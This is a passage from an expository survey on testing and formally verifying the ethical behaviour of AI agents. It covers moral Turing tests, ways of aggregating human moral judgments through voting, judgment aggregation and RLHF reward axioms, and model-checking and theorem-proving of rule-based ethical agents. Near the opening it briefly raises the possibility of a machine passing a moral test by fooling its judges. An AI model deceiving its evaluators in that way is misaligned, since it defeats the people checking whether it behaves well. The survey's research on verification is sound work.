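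*The Moral Turing Test* (Bohn, 2024) defends the test as a sufficiency test, meaning that a machine that passes can act morally, while one that fails might still be able to. This answers the complaint that GPT-4 failed by being too good. It doesn't solve the problem of deception, because a sufficiency test must exclude machines that pass by fooling the judges. Bohn also asks only whether an artificial intelligence can act morally at all. A hospital needs to know whether a particular robot will act morally on its wards, and the ability alone doesn't ensure this, just as many people who can act morally would make bad nurses.

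Arnold and Scheutz seem to be right about the hospital's question, and the two-question test for the care robot shows why. The robot's answers at 0.3 and 0.5 prove something about 0.8 only if the tester knows that the robot maximises a reward of a certain form. The tester can't learn that from the answers, only from knowledge of how the robot works, which Arnold and Scheutz want designers to provide.

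But their proposal suits systems built from explicit rules. For large language models, testers still have to rely mostly on behavioural tests. Inspection also can't show that a system's norms are good. The designers of the smart home that wouldn't evacuate missed the fault in its norms, even though anyone could read them.

### Does agreement show that a decision is right?

Upreti and colleagues want the agent's decisions to match human decisions, partly to validate the agent and partly to make it more socially acceptable and trustworthy. People could accept an agent that is wrong, so achieving the second aim does not guarantee the first.

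Suppose a set of yes-or-no questions has right answers, and people give them 90% of the time. An agent that agrees with people on every question is also right 90% of the time, because it shares all their mistakes. An agent that agrees with them on 89% of the questions could be right anywhere from 79% to 99% of the time, depending on how many of its disagreements are on questions people get wrong. If testers only measure agreement, an agent that corrects nearly all of people's errors gets the same score as one that adds many of its own, and both score worse than an agent that copies all their answers.

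Comparing a program's verdicts with human judgment is more informative when people agree with one another. If nearly everybody gives the same verdict, as in the house fire, and a program disagrees, the program is almost certainly at fault, though even unanimity isn't proof. If three annotators split two to one, agreeing with the majority is very weak evidence that the program is right. Testers should therefore report the unanimous cases separately. Failing one of them is a good reason to look for a fault, while passing them mostly shows that the agent has no obvious fault.

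Anti-realists will see less of a gap between agreement with human judgment and ethical correctness. For them, the main question is what kind of agreement to require, because people's quick verdicts on a short scenario may differ from their judgments after reflection.

Acceptability also matters for its own sake. A patient can reasonably object to a robot that acts on a moral view hardly anyone shares, even if a philosopher could defend that view, because she can't predict what it will do with her secrets. But testers can't measure acceptability just by asking people whether they agree with a machine. Garcia and colleagues found that participants agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had made, whether or not it had. In the hardest personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a trolley, participants agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's.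 A hospital that surveyed its patients about the care robot could get different results depending on whether it told them who had made each decision.

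## Whose judgment is the standard when people disagree?

To test an agent's alignment with human judgment, testers need a human answer for comparison. When people disagree, someone must first combine their judgments into one standard, usually by taking a majority or an average. Methods of combining judgments have provable properties, some of which conflict with other properties a verifier would want.

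### Learning from a million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, let a self-driving car settle dilemmas by a kind of vote. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. The system has four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.
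2. **Learn each voter's preferences.** Each option is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many of the victims are women, doctors or dogs. The system estimates how much weight a voter gives each number. A voter's score for an option is the weighted sum plus some random noise, because people don't always answer consistently.
3. **Summarise.** The system averages the weights of all the voters to get a single model.
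4. **Aggregate.** In an emergency, the car treats the summary model as a population of voters and applies a voting rule to the options it has. If the model gives a ranking a probability of 20%, the car counts it as the ranking of 20% of voters.

The car would use this system only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle it.

The last step requires a voting rule, and common rules can choose different winners. Plurality picks the option with the most first places. The Borda count gives an option a point for every option ranked below it on each ballot and picks the one with the most points. Copeland's rule picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head votes.

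Noothigattu and colleagues use a relation they call swap-dominance to avoid having to choose a rule. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the summary model, an option with a higher weighted sum swap-dominates any option with a lower one, because the noise is the same for all options.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that the option with the highest weighted sum wins, or ties for the win, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The proof is by contradiction:

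1. Suppose a swap-dominates b, but the rule selects b and not a.
2. Some rankings with a above b are more common than their swapped versions. In the surplus ballots, move b up and a down until the two have changed places.
3. These moves only help b and hurt a, so the rule still rejects a.
4. But the ballots are now the original ones with the names a and b exchanged. A rule that treats options alike must therefore select a.

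Plurality, Borda count and Copeland's rule all meet the theorem's conditions, so the car can skip the vote and take the option with the highest weighted sum. The averaging in step 3 therefore effectively determines the winner, and the theorem doesn't show that the voters themselves would have chosen it.

### Taking away an option nobody chose

The ballots of real people needn't contain any swap-dominance. Suppose nine people rank three things the care robot could do about a missed dose.

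| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wait | Tell a nurse | Tell the doctor |
| 3 | Tell the doctor | Tell a nurse | Wait |
| 2 | Tell a nurse | Tell the doctor | Wait |

Under plurality, waiting wins with four first places. Under Borda count and Copeland's rule, telling a nurse wins.

Now suppose no nurse is on duty. This shouldn't matter, because under plurality the robot was going to wait anyway. But the two people who preferred a nurse now support telling the doctor, and that option wins by five votes to four. The robot reveals the secret because an option it had rejected is no longer available.

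*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) defines choice-set stability for any set of options A and any smaller set B taken from A. If at least one winner from A is in B, the winners from B must be exactly the winners from A that are in B.

This differs from the stability that limits how much an agent's response changes when the facts change slightly. Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate their property with a car that should make the same decision whether it carries three passengers or two, but their definition doesn't require this. The definition covers only the removal of options, and removing a passenger instead changes what the options are like.

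No rule that follows the majority between two options can have choice-set stability for every set of ballots. Suppose three people rank the options like this:

- Doctor, nurse, wait
- Nurse, wait, doctor
- Wait, doctor, nurse

Two of the three people prefer the doctor to the nurse, two prefer the nurse to waiting, and two prefer waiting to the doctor. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option a rule selects, a majority prefers another. If only those two options remain, the rule has to switch to the one the majority prefers.

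Fioravanti and colleagues prove that many well-known rules do have choice-set stability when the model of people's preferences ranks the options without cycles and in the same order in every subset. The summary model meets this condition because it gives each option one weighted sum, and the highest sum stays the highest when other options are removed. Like Theorem 4.1, this result describes a property of the summary.

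### What the average leaves out

Averaging voters' models into one summary model can reverse the choice their own models support. Suppose three people judge options that differ only in whether the robot keeps a secret, and their weights on secrecy are 1, 1 and −5. In the model Noothigattu and colleagues use, the first two would each choose secrecy about 84% of the time and the third almost never, for an average of 56%. But the average weight is −1, so in the summary model only 16% favour secrecy, and every voting rule covered by the theorem selects disclosure.

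The model fits large weights when a person answers consistently, so someone who never wavers influences the average more than someone who finds the cases difficult. The third person therefore doesn't necessarily care five times as much as the others.

Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. The summary gave the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. However, this only compares the researchers' models with each other, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the 1.3 million people would actually have chosen.

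The models of individual voters may also be inaccurate. In a simulation with 10 features and five options, the learned models gave the same winner as the true preferences 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% with 100. Moral Machine visitors made about 14 comparisons each, and their models had 23 features. With so few answers, many sets of weights can fit one person's choices perfectly. Noothigattu and colleagues mention later work that improved the models by assuming that voters resemble one another.

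*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) raises a different worry, that a majority can repeatedly override a minority's moral views. Suppose 70% of people care only about safety and 30% care only about privacy. The average weights are then 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for privacy. When one option is safer and the other more private, the minority gets its way only if the gap in privacy is more than 7/3 times the gap in safety. If each gap is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, this happens in about 21% of disputes, which is less than the minority's 30% share of the population. If the two groups instead want opposite things on a single feature, with weights of 1 and −1, the average is 0.4 and the majority wins every time.

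Voting separately on each dispute would be worse for the privacy group, because it would always lose. If a randomly chosen person settled each dispute, the group would decide 30% of them on average, but identical cases could end differently.

Defenders of aggregation argue that individual moral mistakes cancel out in a large group. In a famous contest, the average guess of an ox's weight was very close to the truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to a project that learned from crowds, argues that morality, unlike the ox's weight, has no single, empirically verifiable answer. It also points out that anti-Roma prejudice is a majority view in parts of Europe. This second point holds even if moral questions have true answers, because averaging doesn't remove an error that most people share.

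*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses another analysis of the Moral Machine data and objects that the inferred utilities measure only what people prefer. A utilitarian wants to maximise something valuable in itself, and a preference for saving the young over the old may not reflect that value.

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the website's visitors may have been poorly informed and that letting gender or profession affect who lives is contentious. They point to a later project that used the same approach to distribute donated food in Pittsburgh. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, many of whom answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time. This seems a better use of the method because the voters knew the problem and had a stake in it, though someone still had to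 decide who counted as a stakeholder.

### A majority that contradicts itself

Suppose a hospital agrees that its care robot should tell the doctor about a missed dose only if missing it is dangerous and the patient misunderstood the risk. Three people judge a case.

| | The missed dose is dangerous (p) | The patient misunderstood the risk (q) | Both (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
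| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Daughter | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each person is consistent, the majority can accept p, accept q and reject "p and q". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If a robot matches the majority on all three questions, it contradicts itself, and a verifier could then derive anything from its judgments. So in this case no robot can be both logically consistent and perfectly aligned with the majority.

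A cleverer way of counting votes won't always help. List and Pettit (2002) proved a general impossibility theorem in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. It concerns methods that meet three conditions:

1. **Universal domain.** The method works for any combination of complete and consistent individual judgments.
2. **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgments.
3. **Systematicity.** Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and the method applies the same test to every proposition.

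If two or more people judge p, q, "p and q" and their negations, no method that meets all three conditions always gives the group complete and consistent judgments.

The case above proves this for three people. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Two people accept p and one accepts "not p", and the group has to accept exactly one of these. So the group must always accept either the propositions with two supporters or those with one. In the first case, it accepts p and q but rejects "p and q", which is a contradiction. In the second, it rejects p and q but accepts "p and q", which is also a contradiction.

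The group can escape by giving up one of the conditions, or by leaving some questions open.

| What the group gives up | How it might decide | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Use majorities, but only for groups whose views line up | Needs another method for these three people |
| Anonymity | Follow the pharmacist | Tells the doctor |
| Systematicity | Vote on p and on q, then infer "p and q" | Tells the doctor |
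| Completeness | Accept only what everyone accepts | Has no verdict, because nothing is unanimous |

In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proves that the first escape works if, roughly, the people can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the majority's views are consistent too. The pharmacist, the nurse and the daughter can't be lined up this way, because the pharmacist would have to stand between the other two to satisfy the condition for p and q separately, but at one end to satisfy it for their conjunction.

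Voting on the premises is attractive for a machine, because a verifier can prove that the result is consistent as long as the premises are logically independent. But the robot tells the doctor even though two of the three people think it should keep quiet. With three premises, it can tell the doctor even when all three people think it shouldn't. This happens if each person rejects a different premise, because every premise then passes by two votes to one.

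### How training can overrule everybody

Some methods for training language models can also go against a unanimous judgment, even without any disputed premises. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's responses. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a number, and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. The usual way to fit the rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

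probability of preferring a to b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

where r is the reward. The developer chooses the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test this method against two conditions from voting theory, which they call axioms:

- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers a to b, a ranks above b.
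- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce it, the method outputs that ranking.

If the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of a response's features, the Bradley–Terry method provably fails both axioms, as does every method that minimises a loss from a broad class.

In an example adapted from their proof, each response has two features. A 60% majority gives the features weights of 1 and 3, and a 40% minority gives them weights of −1 and 0.

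| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.005 |

Suppose the developer first trains on A, B and C. The majority ranks them A, B, C and the minority ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The rewards that fit best are evenly spaced, with A one step above B and B one step above C. A scores 1 higher than B on the first feature only, so that feature's weight is one step. B scores 1 higher than C on both features, but its reward is also only one step higher, so the second feature gets a weight of 0.

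The comparisons don't record that the majority cares most about the second feature. Both groups prefer C′ to C, the majority because of the second feature and the minority because of the first, but the learned reward ranks C′ below C.

More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. If the developer adds C′ and similar variants of A and B (each 0.02 lower on the first feature) and trains on every comparison, the weights move only to about 0.26 and 0.02. C′ still ranks below C. The error costs the learner very little, because C and C′ are so similar that their rewards are almost equal in either order, whereas the comparisons between very different responses largely determine the weights. (The published proof contains an incorrect weight vector, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say that correcting it saves the result.)

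Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is made more flexible by using a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. They also suggest treating written principles as the voters, in which case such a failure could mean that a response is less helpful and more toxic than another but still earns a higher reward.

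| Method | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, any rewards allowed, all pairs compared | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry, linear reward | No | No |
| Bradley–Terry, polynomial reward of fixed degree | No | No |
| Linear reward fitted only to the majority's choice on each pair | No | Yes |
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry, linear reward, idealised comparison data | Yes | No |

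The fifth method, from Ge and colleagues, fills a ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins. It assumes that a linear reward can represent any one voter's ranking. The method in the last row, from Hollender and Kraiczy, keeps ordinary training but changes the data so that the differences between compared responses point equally in every direction and are all the same size. Real data won't look like this, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to come closer.

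Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about voters' rankings. They add a separate correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that makes the rewards satisfy both axioms. These corrections aren't available for responses the model hasn't seen, so a developer can deploy only the linear part, which may still violate the axioms. On one dataset of real preferences, their linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry one.

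The impossibility proofs show that violations can occur, but not how often. In the example, the two misordered responses are nearly identical, so the mistake may not matter much. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods. Pareto optimality also depends only on the preferences of the people the developer asked. If they all prefer one response to another because of a shared prejudice, the reward model must rank the responses the same way.

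Pairwise majority consistency may not be desirable. Suppose 51% of a hospital's staff have one set of weights and 49% have another. When the comparisons cover every direction, the axiom requires the reward to rank responses exactly as the 51% do, and to switch to the other group's ranking if a few people change sides. Hollender and Kraiczy point out this jump and suggest that a compromise between the two groups may often be better. A reward model based on such a compromise would fail the axiom, but it would be more stable, and the 49% would sometimes get their way.

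## How are such properties proved of a working agent?

Once people agree on an ethical standard, a verifier still has to show that a particular program follows it. Researchers have done this mainly for agents that choose by explicit, ranked rules. They state the ranking, write the required property as a formula, and check whether it holds whatever information the agent receives about its situation.

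### Where should the aircraft land?

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified the ethical choices of an agent like this, using an uncrewed aircraft as their test case. Dennis and Fisher explain that the design treats normal operation as already ethical, because engineers have tested or verified it. In an emergency the usual routines may not fit, so a planner suggests new plans, perhaps using AI techniques that are hard to verify. The planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it would violate, and the agent picks one. The proof covers the agent's choice among the labelled plans but not the planner.

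The agent's ethical policy is a finite set of principles with a ranking. The notation Eφ means that φ is a principle in force, so the agent counts it as unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. Dennis and Fisher list four principles for an emergency landing, starting with the one that is gravest to violate:

1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

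Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, summarises the rule for comparing plans. Plan P is worse than plan Q if any of these holds:

- P violates a principle and Q violates none.
- Ignoring the principles that both plans violate, P's gravest violation is graver than Q's.
- Those two violations are equally grave, but P violates more principles than Q.

Dennis gives an example in which ignoring shared violations matters. An aircraft can turn left, which damages it and some airport equipment; turn right, which damages it and risks hitting people; or continue, which risks hitting a crewed aircraft. Since both turns damage the aircraft, they are compared only on the damage to equipment and the risk to people. Turning left is better than turning right, and the aircraft turns left.

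In the landing scenario, the four available plans compare as follows.

| Landing site | Principle violated | Place in the ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | None | Best |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property | Tied in the middle |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property | Tied in the middle |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people | Worst |

The tie between the road and the power lines depends on which violations the designers assigned to each. An aircraft that hits a power line will probably damage itself too, and if the designers had added that violation, the road would rank above the power lines.

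An emergency might make any of these plans unavailable. If at least one remains, there are 15 possible combinations of available plans, and the policy determines the choice in nearly all of them.

| Plans available | Number of combinations | What the policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | Land in the empty field |
| No empty field, but the road, the power lines or both | 6 | Land at one of those two |
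| Only the field with people | 1 | Land there |

Dennis and Fisher had a model checker try every combination. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. In symbols, this requirement is roughly

□(B(land on road) → ¬B(empty field available))

where □ means "always" and B means "the agent believes".

A person could check 15 combinations by hand. Dennis describes two further searches, in both of which the aircraft always selected the least unethical plan. In the first, the plans were anonymous and could violate any combination of the principles. In the second, the plans and their consequences were fixed, but each plan could succeed or fail when the aircraft tried it. The general result is that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

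The model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's own program instead of a simplified copy. Whenever the program takes in information about its surroundings, AJPF supplies one possible input and lets the program continue. When that run ends, AJPF returns to the last such point, supplies a different input, and repeats this until it has tried them all. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends AJPF and points out that the checking happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

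### A robot that keeps people out of a hole

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a small robot that simulates the results of its possible actions before it chooses one. In their experiments, other robots stood in for people and headed towards a hole. The robot could save a "person" by driving at them so that they swerved away. It succeeded every time with one person, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

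In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote a robot's "consequence engine", the part that judges its possible actions, so that it could be verified with the model checker AJPF and not only tested. The engine gives each predicted outcome a severity. It keeps the actions with the lowest total severity for people, then, among those, the actions with the lowest total for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

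The researchers first put the engine in a simulated world, a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. AJPF proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that nobody fell in, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. It did prove the weaker claim that if the robot believes someone is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

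A second program, PRISM, calculated probabilities for the same grid. One person never fell in, and the other fell in about 72% of the time. These figures differed greatly from the experimental results, mainly because the simulation was crude. The simulated robot could reach any square in one step, and its first step always took it to a far corner.

The researchers also verified the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a person falls in the hole, the robot falls in, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in one. That makes 16 possibilities for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 for all four, and AJPF explored them all. One of the properties it proved was, in simplified notation,

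□(chosen(a₁) ∧ fall(a₁) → fall(a₂) ∧ fall(a₃) ∧ fall(a₄))

where fall(a) means that the engine predicts action a will leave a person in the hole. In words, the engine chooses an action that lets someone fall only if every other action would too.

A similar property covers the robot's own safety. If the chosen action puts the robot in the hole, then each alternative puts the robot in the hole, puts a person in the hole or involves a person in a collision.

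This second property allows some choices that the ranking rules out. Suppose a person will fall into the hole whatever the robot does, and the robot can either jump in as well or stay out. The actual engine would choose to stay out, since it considers the robot's safety when the actions are equally safe for people. A faulty engine that chose to jump would still satisfy both properties, because staying out also leaves a person in the hole. Checking the two formulas would not reveal the fault, so a verifier also has to check whether the formulas cover everything in the ranking.

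### Asimov's laws as a test case

Four years later, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, verified a similar "governor" for a humanoid robot. They used the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws as a test case, without claiming that the laws are a good ethical code. The laws require the robot to protect people, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority.

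The robot simulates each task it could do and measures how close a person would come to danger, how far the robot would end up from where it was ordered to go, and how close the robot would come to danger. If every task its controller suggests would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could step into the person's path. The governor then compares tasks by the first law, breaks ties by the second, and breaks any remaining ties by the third. After that, it takes into account practical matters such as walking distance.

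For the verification, the researchers replaced the robot's sensors and simulator with an environment that could report anything. For each pair of tasks and each law, it could report that the first task was better, that the second was better or that they were tied. AJPF tried every combination. The property for the second law, which concerns obedience, is

□(B(current task is t₁) ∧ P(t₂ ≺ₒ t₁) → P(t₁ ≺ₕ t₂))

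Here P means the program has calculated something, t₂ ≺ₒ t₁ means t₂ obeys the order better, and t₁ ≺ₕ t₂ means t₁ is safer for the person. In words, the robot picks the less obedient task only if that task is safer for the person.

The other two properties, as the researchers explain them in words, are that the robot never picks a task that is worse for the person than the alternative, and that it picks a task more dangerous to itself only if that task is better by one of the higher laws. (The printed formulas for these two don't match the explanations. The one for the first law has the tasks the wrong way round and would forbid the robot to choose the safer one. This is probably a slip in the article, since AJPF would have rejected that formula.)

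Together, the three properties avoid the gap in the earlier work. The chosen task can't be worse for the person than any alternative. If an alternative is equally good for the person, the chosen task can't be less obedient, and if the two are also equally obedient, it can't be more dangerous to the robot. So the robot compromises on a lower law only when a higher one requires it.

This proves optimality relative to a policy, which here is a ranking rather than a sum of utilities. Dennis and Fisher say they did not check whether the ranking matches what stakeholders value.

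### What happened with three tasks

All three properties would also hold of a robot that never chose a task. The researchers therefore tried to prove that the robot eventually picks one. With three tasks, AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The environment could supply comparisons that ranked the first task above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. These comparisons form a circle, so no task is best and the program selects nothing.

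Three tasks also made the search much larger. Under the three laws, one pair of tasks can compare in 3³ = 27 ways, so the three pairs among three tasks can compare in 27³ = 19,683 ways. The practical tie-breakers repeatedly double this number.

| Search | States in the model | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, any comparisons allowed | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three tasks, any comparisons allowed | Too many | Stopped after a week |
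| Three tasks, no circular comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The last search succeeded because the researchers assumed that the comparisons were transitive, meaning that if one task is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Under this assumption, they also proved that the robot always picks a task eventually. The assumption is reasonable because the comparisons are based on distances, and comparisons of distances are transitive, but the proof now depends on it. Bremner and colleagues mention a method for monitoring such assumptions while the robot is running, so that it can react if one fails.

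They consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three. But in one of their own rescue experiments, the robot compared five tasks (two objects to walk to and three points of interception). The result very likely extends to five, since the program compares tasks in pairs however many there are. AJPF didn't check the five-task case, though, and at this rate of growth it probably couldn't have.

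### Turning a conflict of rules into something provable

A theorem prover can avoid this growth because it reasons about all the cases at once instead of checking them one by one. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (Mermet and Simon, 2016) proposes a theorem-proving method for agents whose moral rules conflict.

They write a moral rule as a condition and a limit on some variable. A self-driving car might have two such rules:

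- Caution: if there is ice, the speed must be at most 30 km/h.
- Respect for other drivers: on a motorway, the speed must be at least 80 km/h.

On an icy motorway the car can't obey both, so nobody could prove that it always does. Mermet and Simon therefore add what they call an ethical rule, which states which moral rule comes first in which circumstances. They then replace the conflicting rules with requirements that the agent can meet. If caution always comes first, the requirements are:

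1. If caution applies, obey it.
2. If caution doesn't apply, obey respect wherever that applies.
3. If both apply and some speed satisfies both, choose such a speed.

For the car, this works out as

ice → speed ≤ 30

(no ice ∧ motorway) → speed ≥ 80

The third requirement adds nothing here because no speed satisfies both rules. These statements are invariants, meaning they must be true at every moment. A theorem prover can then try to derive them from a description of the agent's behaviour.

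Because the priority can change with the circumstances, two conflicting orders of priority could apply at once, a risk that Mermet and Simon don't discuss. Suppose designers put caution first at night and respect first when an ambulance is behind the car. On an icy motorway at night with an ambulance behind, the method would require a speed of at most 30 and at least 80. Designers need to make sure that only one order can apply at a time, and a prover could check this too.

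Mermet and Simon's main example is about lying. Agent A proposes a date for a meeting with B and C. C can't come and has to give each of the others a reason. C prefers not to hurt anyone, and tells the truth when doing so hurts nobody. Of the four possible reasons, two would hurt A (C has a date with A's wife, or A is bad at organising meetings), one would hurt B (C had an accident in the car B lent), and one would hurt nobody (C is ill).

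Mermet and Simon work out what C may tell A. Applying their formulas to B as well gives the last column.

| True reason | What C may tell A | What C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| A date with A's wife | Illness or the car accident | The date with A's wife |
| Illness | Illness | Illness |
| A is bad at organising | Illness or the car accident | A is bad at organising |
| The car accident | The car accident | Anything except the car accident |

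In the first row, C lies to A to spare his feelings, but then has to tell B about the date with A's wife. The rules require this because the news hurts A but not B, who is the one hearing it. A proof that C obeyed the rules would be sound, but A would be no better off once B talked to him. To avoid this, the designers would have to count an answer as hurtful to A if it might reach him.

The method has other limits. Each rule must restrict its variables separately, so the method can't express a rule that on ice the car must drive more slowly the more sharply it turns. A prover's failure to find a proof doesn't show that the agent breaks the rule, because the logic is only semi-decidable, meaning a prover can find a proof if there is one but can't always tell when there isn't. In their examples, Mermet and Simon show what someone would have to prove about agent C, but they don't report a proof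 about an actual program for C.

### Teaching a prover about obligation

The aircraft's policy and Mermet and Simon's requirements state how the agent must act without using the word "ought". Deontic logic has a symbol for obligation, but there are many deontic logics, and writing a separate prover for each would be a lot of work. To avoid this, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre designed LogiKEy, a framework published in 2020. They translate deontic logics into higher-order logic, for which good general-purpose provers already exist.

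In standard deontic logic, "it ought to be that A" becomes

(OA)(w) = ∀v (R(w, v) → A(v))

R(w, v) means world v is ideal by the standards of world w. Under the formula, A ought to be the case in w if A is true in every world that is ideal by w's standards. The prover needs no special rules for obligation, because its input is an ordinary statement about worlds.

A short proof using the earlier example of the doctor who ought to save each of two patients (OA and OB) shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of logic.

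1. A is true in every ideal world, because OA.
2. B is true in every ideal world, because OB.
3. So "A and B" is true in every ideal world.
4. So O(A and B).

This is the agglomeration principle, which Bernard Williams rejected. Here it is a theorem, so anyone who uses this translation accepts it, even unintentionally. If the logic also requires at least one ideal world, and no possible world contains both rescues, a prover will derive a contradiction from the doctor's two duties. Designers who agree with Williams have to translate a different logic. LogiKEy suits this because users can swap logics and see which conclusions change.

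A proof of this kind can show that a set of rules is contradictory or that one obligation follows from others. To prove anything about a particular robot, one also needs a description of how the robot behaves.

Priya and Rao's deontic temporal logic, from 2025, adds operators for time. Drechsler and Plump report that Priya and Rao used it with an automated theorem prover to specify and verify requirements such as fairness and explainability. The systems they examined were COMPAS, which American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and programs that predict whether to grant a loan. An invented requirement for a lender shows what such formulas look like:

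□(denied(x) → O◇explained(x))

The symbol ◇ means "eventually". In words, whenever the lender denies applicant x a loan, it ought to be the case that x eventually gets an explanation.

This formula could be true of a lender that never explains anything, because it states only that the lender ought to. To show that a system does what it should, a verifier has to prove the version without the O:

□(denied(x) → ◇explained(x))

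"Eventually" also sets no deadline, so no record of the lender's past behaviour could prove that it had broken the rule. A requirement to explain within 30 days would be easier to check and more useful to the applicant.

The aircraft's agent has a program made of explicit rules, which AJPF can run. But before a theorem prover can examine a prediction system like COMPAS, someone has to describe the system in logical statements. The prover's conclusions are about those statements, and if they come from a sample of past decisions, the proof may not cover the next applicant.

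### Counting violations from the top down

Drechsler and Plump's Formal Raising ranks properties much as the aircraft does, but also counts violations at each level. For an action a and a priority level Π, let

V_Π(a) = the number of properties at level Π that a violates

The program finds the highest level at which the two actions' counts differ and selects the action with the lower count at that level. If the counts are equal at every level, it reports a tie.

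In their main example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50.

| | Life (100) | Truthfulness (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the attacker the truth | 1 | 0 |
| Give a false location | 0 | 1 |

The counts already differ at level 100, so the program prefers the lie without needing an explicit exception for lying to save a life. It still records the lie as a violation of truthfulness. Williams would probably have approved of keeping that record, although the program doesn't use it to make amends.

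Designers can also mark a property as hard. The program rejects an action that violates a hard property whenever some alternative violates none. Drechsler and Plump use non-discrimination as their example, and imagine a discriminatory action that would avoid a minor inconvenience. But protection of life isn't hard in their illustrative list. So if saving someone's life required using a discriminatory criterion, and letting them die violated no hard property, the program would let them die. Few people who approved of the rule based on the minor inconvenience would have expected that. Designers could make protection of life hard too, but then every option might violate a hard property, in which case the program as printed falls back on the ordinary priorities.

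Drechsler and Plump demonstrate their scheme on examples and don't report a proof about the program, but some useful facts about it are easy to prove by hand. Each action gets a list of counts, with hard violations first, and the program orders these lists the way a dictionary orders words. This ordering can't contain a cycle, so in any finite set of actions, at least one has no other ranked above it. The program also has choice-set stability, because an action's counts don't depend on which other actions are available.

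Some rankings that start with the gravest violation lack these features. Suppose harming a patient and harming a visitor are equally grave, lying is less grave, and lateness, noise and wasted power are minor. A robot has three plans.

| Plan | Violations |
|---|---|
| P | Harms a patient, lies |
| Q | Harms a visitor, is late, makes noise |
| R | Harms a patient, is late, makes noise, wastes power |

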